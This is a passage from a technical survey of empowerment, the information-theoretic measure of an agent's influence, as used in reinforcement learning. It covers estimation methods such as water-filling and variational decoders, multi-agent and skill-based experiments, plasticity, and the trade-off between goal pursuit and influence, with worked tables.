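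Race uses a circular track. Its oracle usually drives the agent round correctly, but in a few places it steers the agent off the track, and the agent crashes and has no empowerment left. Without noise, both kinds of empowerment keep the agent on the track fairly well. With $\alpha = 0.25$, open-loop empowerment fails almost completely, while process empowerment still largely works. A few of the paths stop at places where no available action would increase empowerment.

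Tiomkin and colleagues call this use of the measure *empowerment cushioning*. The oracle supplies the direction, and empowerment keeps the agent away from places where it would lose control. They suggest solving a simple, noiseless version of a problem first and adding the cushioning afterwards, for example when moving a robot from a simulation to the real world. The designer would then not need to anticipate every disturbance.

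The evidence for cushioning consists mainly of drawings of individual paths in two small worlds. Tiomkin and colleagues do not report how often the agents succeeded over repeated runs, so it is unclear how much safer the cushion makes them. None of the worlds had a lasting source of randomness that might attract the agent. A hallway with a roulette wheel in a side room would have tested whether the credit for chance can mislead an agent.

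### Choosing between the definitions

Researchers use "closed-loop empowerment" for several different quantities. For example, *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents directed information from actions to observations as Capdepuy's extension of the original definition to agents with feedback. This extension lets the actions respond to events, and it also counts every observation instead of only the last. The second change alone raises the reliable lamp's score from 1 bit to 2.

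Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that maximum directed information can never be lower than either endpoint measure, because the policies it allows include all the scripts and the path it scores includes the final state. Process empowerment can't be lower than the endpoint measures either, because the agent's choice of policy can affect the final state only through the history. But process empowerment can be higher or lower than maximum directed information, as the examples of the lamp with reliable buttons and the coin show. For a single action, all four measures are equal.

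Open-loop empowerment remains in use partly because it takes less computation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses it for groups of agents with continuous states and actions. The method approximates the effect of small changes in the actions with linear equations, then calculates the capacity with a standard procedure for linear channels. Tiomkin and colleagues expect action sequences fixed in advance to do badly in this setting, because interacting agents have to react to one another.

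In worlds with separate states, four actions and four steps give 256 scripts. If each action can also lead to any of four cells, as happens in the wind, there are 65,536 histories of actions and outcomes, and the alternating algorithm works through all of them. In a Markov decision process this is unnecessary. Only the last state and action enter the simplified formula, so policies need to depend only on the current state and the step number.

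Closed-loop endpoint empowerment is much harder to calculate exactly, because a direct calculation has to treat every deterministic feedback policy as a possible input. In the corridor of three cells, an agent with ten moves has 59,049 scripts but about 23 trillion such policies. In larger worlds, researchers train neural networks to find a useful set of policies instead.

In the table, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

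| Objective | What it counts | When it agrees with the others | Cost of an exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop endpoint, $\max I(A_{1:n}; S_{n+1})$ | End states that fixed scripts can bring about reliably | Equals the next two if there is no noise | $\lvert A\rvert^n$ scripts in every round |
| Closed-loop endpoint, $\max I(Z; S_{n+1})$ | End states that feedback policies chosen in advance can bring about reliably | Equals the open-loop form if there is no noise, or if only the last action affects the end state | Up to $\lvert A\rvert^{1+(n-1)\lvert S\rvert}$ policies |
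| Process, $\max I(S_{n+1}; S_{2:n}, A_{1:n})$ | Variety of end states, whether it comes from the agent or from chance, minus the noise in the last step | Equals both endpoint forms if there is no noise | Up to $(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert)^n$ histories as published; about $n\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert$ probabilities in a Markov decision process |
| Directed information, $\max I(A \to S)$ | Whole paths that the agent's choices can bring about reliably | Equals the other three if there is no noise and only one path leads to each end state | About $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert$ multiplications per round without noise, and more if actions have several outcomes |

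## Estimating the objective in large and continuous environments

Calculating open-loop empowerment exactly requires a table with a row for every script, and the number of scripts grows exponentially with the horizon. The recursion for directed information doesn't list the scripts, but it still has to visit every state. Neither calculation is possible for a robot whose joint angles can take infinitely many values.

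Continuous values also make influence harder to define. If outcomes were perfectly predictable and sensors perfectly precise, an agent could encode a message of any length in the exact angle of one joint, and its capacity would be infinite almost everywhere. Methods for continuous worlds therefore add noise, which determines how small a difference counts. If the actions are continuous too, the methods also limit their strength. Even then, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that no general algorithm exists for the capacity of a continuous channel, so researchers have to approximate it.

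### Sampling the outcomes

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, allowed continuous states but kept a short list of actions. For each script, their program draws 200 random outcomes around the predicted result. It then runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, using averages over these samples in place of sums over all states. The program must compare each script's samples with every other script, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of scripts. With five actions, a horizon of three steps takes about 3 million comparisons for a single state, and a horizon of ten would take about 19 quadrillion.

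Their first test was a one-metre pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The motor has only about half the torque needed to hold the pendulum out horizontally, so the agent must swing it back and forth to get it up. Looking three steps ahead, the greedy agent swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced. The pendulum moved almost as it did under a controller optimised to get it up as fast as possible.

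The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. In one case it recovered from a fall to one side but not from the mirror-image fall. The physics is the same on both sides, and the difference disappeared when the researchers drew more samples. The third task was a gymnast on a high bar who can push only with the hips and has to reach a handstand. The agent succeeded, but its actions included a balancing controller the researchers designed for the handstand. This controller is useless in other positions, so the agent still had to find its own way up.

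Jung and colleagues chose the noise and the horizon for each task by trial and error, and used the shortest horizon that had the desired effect. The formula contains no goal, but they knew what success looked like when they tuned it. The noise level matters because with too little noise, every action sequence has a distinct result and all states look equally good, while with too much, no sequence has a distinct result.

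In another experiment, the agent had to learn the pendulum's physics as it acted, using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An action with a very uncertain result received a score close to the maximum, which encouraged the agent to try it. The agent reached its final level of performance within 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given balancing as an explicit goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the states, and ended up somewhat better at the task. The empowerment agent may have learned faster partly because Gaussian processes can generalise from a few examples, while RMAX stored what it learned in a grid and had to fill in the cells one by one.

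### Treating small pushes as a Gaussian channel

A faster method works without a list of scripts. If an agent's pushes are small, their effects are almost linear, so a push twice as strong moves the final state twice as far. Let $a$ be the list of all pushes within the horizon and $\bar{s}$ the state the agent would reach by doing nothing. Then

$$S' \approx \bar{s} + F(s)\,a + \text{noise},$$

where the matrix $F(s)$ contains the effect of each push on each part of the final state. It comes from differentiating the equations of motion along the path the agent would follow without pushing. The approximation is linear in the pushes only, and $F$ can vary in complicated ways from state to state.

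If the noise is Gaussian, a standard matrix decomposition splits this channel into directions that don't interfere with one another. The gain $g_i$ of a direction is the squared effect of a unit push divided by the variance of the noise. An agent that uses random pushes of variance $P_i$ in each direction, with a total budget of $P$, has a capacity of

$$C = \max_{P_1 + P_2 + \dots = P}\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \log_2 (1 + g_i P_i).$$

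The best way to divide the budget is called *water-filling*. Imagine a tank whose floor has a different height, $1/g_i$, under each direction. When we pour in an amount $P$ of water, it settles at a common level $\mu$, and the depth above each part of the floor is the share for that direction:

$$P_i = \max(0,\; \mu - 1/g_i).$$

Suppose a unit push moves a trolley 2 centimetres forwards or 1 centimetre sideways, and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The gain is 4 forwards and 1 sideways, so the floor is at 0.25 forwards and 1 sideways.

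| Budget | Forward share | Sideways share | Capacity (bits) | With an even split (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 1.70 | 1.66 |
| 8 | 4.375 | 3.625 | 3.21 | 3.20 |

A weak agent should push only forwards, because sideways pushes would mostly disappear in the noise. A stronger agent uses both directions, and exactly how it divides its pushes between them matters less as its strength grows.

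Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, used this method with a horizon of half a second, divided into steps of a thousandth of a second. Even with only two possible pushes per step, there would be about $10^{150}$ scripts. Water-filling needs only a matrix whose size grows in proportion to the number of steps. (They describe the gains as the singular values of $F$, but the capacity formula requires the squares.)

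The pendulum had a much weaker motor than the one in the earlier study, with about a tenth of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The greedy agent pushed as hard as it could for about 13 seconds, until the pendulum had enough energy to reach the top, and then kept it there with very small pushes. The agent also balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a cart. In each case it had a correct model of the physics.

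The method also helps explain why the agent favours an upright pendulum. Gravity amplifies any small displacement from the upright position, but pulls a hanging pendulum back. For the pendulum length in these simulations, half a second after a small push, its effect is about 2.3 times as large at the top as at the bottom. The agent seeks out states in which small pushes have large effects, which are often unstable states that a control engineer would want to stabilise.

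Tiomkin and colleagues argue that their method unifies several accounts of intrinsic motivation. Their generalised empowerment has three settings, which are how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and how long an observer watches the states. If the observer watches only the final state, the measure is ordinary empowerment. If the agent also acts only once and the final state is distant, the measure is closely related to *Lyapunov exponents*, which describe how fast small disturbances grow. If the agent acts once and the observer watches the whole path afterwards, it resembles *causal entropic forcing*, a theory in which agents seek states with the greatest variety of future paths. Agents maximising any of the three versions swung the pendulum up.

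The link to Lyapunov exponents is informative because it connects influence to a well-understood property of physical systems. The claim about causal entropic forcing is weaker, because that theory counts all future variety, including variety the agent can't control, while the version here counts only the effects of the agent's actions. The family also leaves out directed information over several steps, since the observer starts watching only after the last action.

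The linear approximation can miss influence that requires more than a small action. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that water-filling adjusts only the spread of the probing actions, while their average stays at zero. The agent therefore measures only what small pushes around doing nothing could achieve. A light switch that needs a firm press doesn't respond to a small push, so its entry in $F$ is zero and the agent would detect no influence over it. Tiomkin and colleagues themselves doubt that the greedy method could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot.

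If the equations of motion are unknown, the agent can learn the matrix. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) trains neural networks to estimate it from samples, including camera images, and then calculates the capacity in the usual way. Later work has used this method, Latent-GCE, as a baseline.

### Several agents at once

Water-filling is fast enough to calculate the empowerment of many agents together. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent treats the others' actions as noise on its own channel. The agents take turns redoing their water-filling until none can gain by changing its mixture of probing actions. Each then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment, assuming the others do nothing at that moment.

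In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each agent controlled the motor of one. Each agent's sensor reported only its own pendulum's angle. When one motor was much stronger, that agent's pendulum reached the top and held the other down. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could stand upright together, although each agent then usually had less empowerment than a dominant one would. In a variant, one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other agent could then get its pendulum upright even with a motor that was too weak to do so when each agent maximised its own empowerment.

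The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents. A built-in rule turned each agent towards its neighbours' heading, and the agent could add some steering of its own. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the whole flock soon flew in one direction and the agents lost most of their control over their headings. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where every other agent maximised one leader's empowerment, the followers aligned with each other and the leader flew against them.

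This behaviour depends on the choice of sensor, and with this one the agents scored only by controlling their headings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* contrasts this behaviour with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents tried to keep as many different views of their surroundings as possible. Those agents had a similar objective but perceived different things, and they stayed together and flew in the same direction instead of splitting up.

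### Guessing the action from its result

If the dynamics are unknown and the actions may be large, researchers can train a neural network to guess what the agent did. Influence is high if the guesses are good. To turn this into a formula, write the mutual information as the uncertainty about the script before seeing the result, minus the uncertainty afterwards:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s) = H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 p(a \mid s, s')\bigr].$$

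The true probability $p(a \mid s, s')$ is usually unknown, so the network, called a *decoder*, supplies an estimate $q(a \mid s, s')$ instead. The difference between the two averages is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(a \mid s, s')] - \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a \mid s, s')] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\bigr] \ge 0.$$

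This divergence is never negative, so replacing $p$ with $q$ can only lower the result:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 q(a \mid s, s')\bigr].$$

David Barber and Felix Agakov derived this *variational lower bound* in 2003, and Mohamed and Rezende (2015) applied it to empowerment in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Its advantage is that the agent can estimate the average from examples of what happened after its actions, without knowing the probability of every possible outcome.

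A lamp with two buttons that each work nine times in ten illustrates how a poor decoder affects the estimate. The agent presses each button half the time, so the true information is 0.531 bits.

| Probability the decoder gives to the button that matches the lamp | Estimated influence (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.363 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 0.323 |
| 0.1 | −2.005 |

If the decoder has learned nothing, the estimated influence is zero. Too much confidence also lowers the estimate, and the decoder at 0.99 lowers it more than the underconfident one at 0.7. If the decoder swaps the buttons, the estimate is negative, although true mutual information never is.

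An agent that relies on the estimate will prefer familiar forms of influence. If it has practised with a lamp but never touched a piano, its decoder can't infer from the sound which keys the agent pressed. The piano then gets a low score, although it offers many more distinguishable outcomes than the lamp. The agent therefore has little reason to collect the experience that would correct the estimate.

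Mohamed and Rezende alternate between two steps. They first train the decoder on past experience to predict the actions one at a time, in order, from the start and end states. They then adjust the distribution over action sequences to favour those the decoder can identify. Another network learns to predict the resulting empowerment directly from the state, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the optimisation in every state. The agent uses these predictions as a reward for ordinary planning. In worlds small enough for an exact calculation, the agent's behaviour matched the exact solution. The method also worked from raw images.

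The same bound could be used for directed information. For each one-step term, a decoder would guess a single action from the states before and after it, and the agent would receive a reward of $\log_2 q(a \mid s, s') - \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$. The ideal decoder is the inverse channel in Tiomkin and Tishby's equations. Most work on large environments instead measures how a whole pattern of behaviour affects later states.

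### From scripts to skills

Scripts can't react to what happens along the way, so *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) replaces them with skills, which it calls options. The basic version works as follows:

1. In the starting state $s_0$, the agent draws a label $z$ at random with probability $p(z)$.
2. It follows the policy for that label, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, until the policy ends in a state $s_f$.
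3. A decoder looks at the first and last states and estimates the probability of the label, $q(z \mid s_0, s_f)$.
4. The agent receives a reward of $\log_2 q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log_2 p(z)$. Training improves the decoder's guesses and makes the skills easier to tell apart.

With eight equally likely labels, a skill that the decoder always recognises earns $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \frac18$, or 3 bits. If two skills end in the same place, the decoder can give each a probability of only one half, and each earns 2 bits. On average, the reward is a lower bound on the information that the final state carries about the label, so it estimates closed-loop endpoint empowerment. *Variational Intrinsic Control* also describes a version without labels, in which the agent's path serves as the skill. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) finds that this version's reward is biased, which keeps the agent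 from reaching the maximum.

Once the decoder recognises all eight skills, the reward can't rise further, even if the skills hardly differ. A robot that bends one knee to eight slightly different angles earns the full 3 bits if its sensor is precise enough, so it has no reason to learn to walk. More recent methods restrict the form of the decoder so that it can only distinguish skills that move far apart.

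Skills learned this way maximise effective empowerment, usually from a fixed starting point, but the agent doesn't learn where it would be best to start. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second policy to learn this, in a method called SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment"). In each episode, this policy moves the agent somewhere, and the agent then carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. A place scores highly if the decoder can recognise the skills used from it, and the score is the reward for the policy that moved the agent there. The score is a lower bound on potential empowerment because the skills may not be optimal and the decoder may be imperfect.

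They tested SEE in two simulations of continuous movement. One has a four-legged robot, called an ant, in a closed arena with a ball. When the measure covered all 42 variables of the state, the ant went to the centre and its skills took it from there in different directions. When the measure covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and its skills kicked it in different directions. In the other simulation, a robot gripper moved behind three blocks and stayed there, where it could knock them about. The baselines, Latent-GCE and Mohamed and Rezende's method, both seek high open-loop empowerment. With these methods, the ant barely moved in the first task and did not reliably approach the ball in the second, and the gripper disturbed the blocks but did not stay close to them.

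The largest test used a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent observed 1,345 numbers at each step and chose from 17 actions. After a billion steps of training, it completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier result for an agent driven only by intrinsic motivation was about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agent gathered wood and saplings, made tools and fought off zombies. Early in training, it also built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. An agent rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting.

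This is good evidence that maximising empowerment can produce complex behaviour in a large world, but the designers' choice of variables helped. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured influence only over the agent's inventory, to avoid crediting the agent for skills such as lowering its own health. This measure gives the agent a direct reason to collect materials and make tools, and many of the achievements are for doing that. The description of the shelter is based on individual examples, with no count of how often agents built one.

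The method also needed different decoders for different environments. In Crafter, the best decoder took the skill's starting state into account, as the definition of empowerment requires. In the ant task with all 42 variables, training with this decoder led to skills made up of tiny movements that carried a lot of information but produced no meaningful behaviour. For the continuous tasks, the researchers therefore used a decoder that estimates a slightly different quantity. Training the two policies separately, without switching between them in the same episode, made the results less reliable.

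### Comparing the two kinds of empowerment

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, compared potential and effective empowerment as ways to prepare an agent for a later task. They used a grid world small enough for exact calculation. One agent learned to seek cells with high empowerment, which they call a capacity-maximising policy. The other followed a capacity-achieving policy, using the mixture of actions that attains the capacity in its current cell. Both agents then learned to reach particular goals.

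To avoid having to choose a horizon, they defined *discounted empowerment* as a weighted sum over many horizons:

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s).$$

At a horizon of 32 steps, ordinary empowerment was nearly the same in every cell. Including shorter horizons in the sum preserves the differences between cells. In the corridor of three cells, for example, only the one-step term differs between the middle and the ends, and it gives the middle an advantage of 0.58 bits. Schneider and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95 throughout and found that its exact value made little difference.

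With REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that learns from the total reward of each episode, both pre-trained agents learned their goals faster than an agent that started from scratch, and the capacity-maximising agent was the fastest. The researchers then tried this type of pre-training with other algorithms. They trained REINFORCE and actor-critic agents on every possible goal, with 835 runs per algorithm. Actor-critic methods, which also learn to predict rewards, benefited less than REINFORCE. With pre-training, DQN, which learns a value for each action, learned faster and reached better final results. PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method, showed no clear gain.

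Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment makes learning less erratic, and that PPO gains little because it already has other ways to steady learning. They compared agents pre-trained with empowerment only with agents that had no pre-training, so another kind of pre-training, such as rewarding curiosity, might have worked equally well. They leave estimating empowerment in larger environments to future work.

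The table shows what the agents in this section maximise.

| Work | How it estimates influence | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Sampled outcomes of each script | Potential empowerment |
| Tiomkin and colleagues (2024) | Gaussian channel | Potential empowerment |
| *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* | Gaussian channel with other agents as noise | Potential empowerment, its own or another agent's |
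| Mohamed and Rezende | Decoder for scripts | Potential empowerment |
| *Variational Intrinsic Control* | Decoder for skills | Effective empowerment |
| Schneider and colleagues | Exact calculation | Potential empowerment (capacity-maximising) or effective empowerment (capacity-achieving) |
| Ji and colleagues, SEE | Decoder for skills | Potential empowerment with one policy, effective empowerment with the other |

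### Control that an agent only believes it has

An agent that learns about its world can be wrong about how much influence it has. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the capacity of the real channel *objective empowerment* and the capacity of the channel in the agent's model *subjective empowerment*. If a lamp's buttons do nothing but the agent believes they work nine times in ten, its subjective empowerment is 0.531 bits and its objective empowerment is zero.

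One example is a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. The agent can enter either arm, where it will be trapped, or first look at a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before it looks, the two arms have the same expected results, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, entering an arm or looking at the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it looks, all three actions have different expected results, and its empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. Once it is trapped, its empowerment is zero. As in the experiment with the robot dog, gaining knowledge is enough to raise empowerment.

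Wilson and colleagues gave their agent correct beliefs, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when subjective and objective empowerment differ. The result also depends on how they defined the observations. In a standard version of the maze, with 24 possible observations, the agent can distinguish all three actions from the start and gains nothing by looking at the cue.

A wrong belief can also leave the number of bits unchanged, as with the lamp switch that does the opposite of what its button indicates. An agent that misread the cue would still have 1.58 bits by either measure, but it would go to the wrong arm and get a shock.

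Whether an agent discovers that it lacks control depends on how it estimates its influence. If it calculates empowerment from its model alone, it still assigns the dead buttons 0.531 bits. The agent may go to the lamp and stay there without pressing anything, since it never has to carry out its probing actions. Testing a decoder on real results would reveal the mistake. If the lamp now changes at random, a decoder that gives the buttons a 90% chance of working scores −0.74 bits, and with more experience its score rises to the true value of zero.

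SEE has this advantage because the agent tries skills in the places it visits. Latent-GCE depends on a learned model, which needs examples of many different action sequences from high-empowerment states. In the ball task, Latent-GCE agents sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where they should have had less influence over it. A model that overestimated their control in the corner would explain this, although Ji and colleagues did not test for it.

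## How pursuing a goal differs, and how the two can be combined

Suppose an agent stands in a hub with doors to four rooms. It has three steps, and at each step it can wait or walk through a door, which locks behind it. If its goal is to be in the second room, it walks in on the first step. An observer who knows the goal can predict this, and so learns nothing new from the action about what happens next. An agent that maximises directed information has to act in ways that such an observer can't predict.

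Ruiz-Serra and colleagues express the contrast as an equation. Let $G$ be the agent's goal, which stays the same throughout and which an observer may not know. For any policy,

$$I(A \to S) = I(G; S) + I(A \to S \mid G).$$

The term $I(G; S)$ is *goal revelation*, the number of bits that the states reveal about the goal. The rest is *goal-blind influence*, the directed information that remains for an observer who already knows the goal.

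### Why a determined agent sends nothing extra

The proof takes a few lines. Consider how much the goal and the actions so far, taken together, tell an observer about the next state. We can count the goal last or first:

$$\begin{aligned} I(G, A_{1:t};\, S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t}) &= I(A_{1:t};\, S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t}) + I(G;\, S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t}) \\ &= I(G;\, S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t}) + I(A_{1:t};\, S_{t+1} \mid S_{1:t}, G). \end{aligned}$$

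The last term of the top line is zero because the environment responds to the actions, not to the goal behind them. Setting the two lines equal and summing over the steps gives the split.

If the agent's policy is deterministic for each goal, its first action depends only on the goal and the starting state, and each later action depends only on the goal, the states so far and the earlier actions. Someone who knows the goal and sees the states can therefore work out every action, so goal-blind influence is zero, even in a noisy world where the agent has to react to chance events.

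The table applies the split to the hub, with four equally likely goals, one for each room. All values are in bits.

| What the agent does | Directed information | Goal revelation | Goal-blind influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight into the room it wants | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Walks into the room it wants, at a random one of the three steps | 3.58 | 2 | 1.58 |
| Ignores its goal and walks straight into a random room | 2 | 0 | 2 |
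| Maximises directed information | 3.70 | 0 | 3.70 |

There are 13 possible trajectories, because the agent can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or wait throughout. The maximising agent makes them all equally likely, so it ends up in any particular room only three times in 13. The agent that walks straight to its goal needs 2 bits of the channel's capacity, enough to pick one room out of four, and would need no more if the capacity were larger.

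An agent that enters the right room at a random time always reaches its goal and sends almost the maximum amount of information, as the second row of the table shows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' conclusion that maximising directed information and pursuing a goal are "opposite activities" is therefore a little too strong. The two aims conflict when delay makes the outcome worse or only one route is acceptable. Otherwise they are compatible, but the goal gives the agent no reason to randomise.

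The amount of information an agent's behaviour sends about its goal also depends on what the observer already knows. A taxi that takes the shortest route to an address sends information about the address to people on the pavement, but none to the passenger who gave it to the driver. Different goals can also lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two courses of action, an observer can learn at most one bit about which goal the agent has.

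To measure these effects in less tidy settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was a goal. The average capacity was 0.585 bits. An agent that always took the best action for its goal sent 0.497 bits, or 85 percent of the average capacity, and all of this information was goal revelation. In a third of the situations, at least two goals had the same best action. Pursuit and influence are more likely to agree in these situations because every outcome is something the agent might want. The share would be much lower in an environment where the agent could control many things that had no bearing on its goals.

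### The flow in the other direction

An agent with a goal may send little information, but it often has to take some in. A person has to watch where they are going when walking through a narrow door, but can look away when crossing an empty field. Tiomkin and Tishby ask how little information an agent can take from its environment and still collect a given reward. They consider a machine whose sensor delivers, say, 8 bits at each step while its processor can turn only 3 of them into actions.

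Their agent remembers its last state $s$ and action $a$, so only the part of the new state $s'$ that it couldn't predict is news. The information it uses is the effect of this news on its next action $a'$, which again obeys a Bellman equation:

$$J(s, a) = I(S'; A' \mid s, a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, J(s', a').$$

The agent minimises $J - \beta Q$, where $Q$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much information a point of reward is worth.

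The test was a maze of 625 cells in which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the target. The short route passes through a narrow door. With a weight of $\beta = 0.05$, the agent takes this route, and its use of information peaks at the 31st cell, the entrance to the door. With $\beta = 0.005$, it goes the long way round. The equations use natural logarithms, so the penalty for 20 extra steps would be equivalent to 1.44 bits at the higher weight but only 0.14 bits at the lower one. At the lower weight, avoiding the door reduces the agent's use of information by more than the penalty for the extra steps.

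There is a mistake in the published solution, however, which changes what the maze shows. To solve the problem, Tiomkin and Tishby write the information in one step as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(a' \mid s')}{q(a' \mid s, a)}\right],$$

where $q$ is a guess at the next action before the new state is known. They then minimise over both $\pi$ and $q$. Their equation 21 gives the best $q$ as uniform, with the same probability for every action. But the part that depends on $q$ is the average surprise of someone who guesses the action with probabilities $q$, and this is lowest when the guesses match how often the actions really occur:

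$$q^*(a' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a' \mid s').$$

The uniform distribution is correct only if this average is uniform. Any guess other than this average overestimates the information. The table shows the difference, in bits per step, for an agent with four actions.

| How the agent chooses its next action | True information | With a uniform $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always walks straight ahead | 0 | 2 |
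| Walks ahead, but corrects its course after a slip, which happens one time in ten | 0.469 | 2 |
| Follows an arrow that points in a new random direction at every step | 2 | 2 |
| Picks an action at random and ignores its surroundings | 0 | 0 |

A uniform $q$ penalises the agent for acting predictably, even when it could choose its actions without observing its surroundings. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* lists this choice as the special case that gives *entropy regularisation*, a standard reinforcement learning technique that rewards random actions.

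If moves in the maze always succeed, the last state and action determine the new state, so the true information is zero for every policy. The agent should then take the short route for any positive $\beta$. Tiomkin and Tishby don't give the probability of a failed move, so the change of route may reflect the need to look, the penalty for acting predictably, or both. A peak at the door would fit either explanation, since a random step is most likely to hit a wall there.

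### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues treat this inward flow as a capacity in its own right. They define an agent's *plasticity* as the greatest directed information from observations to actions over a chosen set of environments,

$$\mathfrak{P} = \max_{e} I(O \to A).$$

If the set contains only one environment, plasticity is the directed information in that environment. An agent that follows a fixed script, such as always taking the same action, has no plasticity. The definition mirrors that of closed-loop empowerment, with the agent and environment swapped. When two people play poker, each player's actions are the other's observations, so one player's plasticity is the other's empowerment.

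For a particular agent in a particular environment, the two quantities have a joint limit. Over the same $n$ steps, with $|A|$ possible actions and $|O|$ possible observations,

$$I(A \to O) + I(O \to A) \le n \log_2 \min(|A|, |O|).$$

This follows from the conservation law and the limits on the entropy of the actions and the observations. (Abel and colleagues' formula counts $b - a$ steps in a period from step $a$ to step $b$, which is one too few. It would give a limit of zero for a single press of a perfect switch, although the press can send one bit.) Abel and colleagues also construct cases in which one quantity reaches the limit and forces the other to zero.

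They illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, a coin flip decides whether the light is on. The lever has more effect in each room to the right, and in the last room the mouse fully controls the light. The mouse can therefore learn the most from the light in the leftmost room and affect it the most in the rightmost. The room only determines what is possible, though, so a mouse that ignores the light has zero plasticity even in the leftmost room.

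The limit applies to the total, so an agent well below it can raise both quantities. An agent that always presses "on" at the unreliable lamp has neither, but it gains some of each if it presses at random and then copies the lamp.

Under these definitions, an agent with one known goal and a deterministic policy can receive information from its environment but sends none. A thermostat in a draughty house, for example, has positive plasticity and sends no information, yet it steers the temperature well. Abel and colleagues' warning that an agent with too little empowerment cannot steer therefore makes sense only if empowerment is a capacity, meaning the influence the agent could have under some other policy. Their suggestion that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment also depends on this meaning, because if empowerment meant actual influence, no deterministic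 chess program would be an agent.

Another limitation of plasticity is that it is zero for every agent in a world without noise. As in the maze, the agent's past actions already determine what it will see. Abel and colleagues suggest instead measuring how observations affect an agent's limited memory or beliefs, since an agent that has forgotten part of its past can still be surprised.

### Empowerment with a floor under the reward

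Nothing so far stops a designer from wanting both, an agent that pursues a goal and keeps as much influence as the goal allows. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measure how much that is. They keep the definition of open-loop empowerment but allow only mixtures of probing actions that are good enough for the goal:

$$\bar{\mathcal{E}}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_{1:n})} I(A_{1:n};\, S_{n+1} \mid S_1 = s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s, A_{1:n})\bigr] \ge \bar{Q}_s.$$

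Here $Q(s, a_{1:n})$ is the reward the agent can expect if it carries out the script and then acts optimally, and $\bar{Q}_s$ is the floor. The calculation uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with one change. In each round, the algorithm multiplies the probability of a script by $e^{\,d + \mu Q}$ instead of $e^{\,d}$, where $d$ measures, in nats, how much the script's distribution of outcomes differs from the average across scripts. The weight $\mu$ is zero if the mixture of scripts found without the floor already meets it, and otherwise rises with the floor.

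Take a lamp with perfectly reliable buttons and an owner who gives a reward of 1 whenever it is lit.

| How often the lamp must be lit | Goal-directed empowerment (bits) | Weight $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| At least half the time | 1.000 | 0 |
| At least 75 percent | 0.811 | 1.10 |
| At least 90 percent | 0.469 | 2.20 |
| At least 99 percent | 0.081 | 4.60 |
| Always | 0 | Infinite |

The first concessions to the goal cost little influence, and the last ones cost a great deal.

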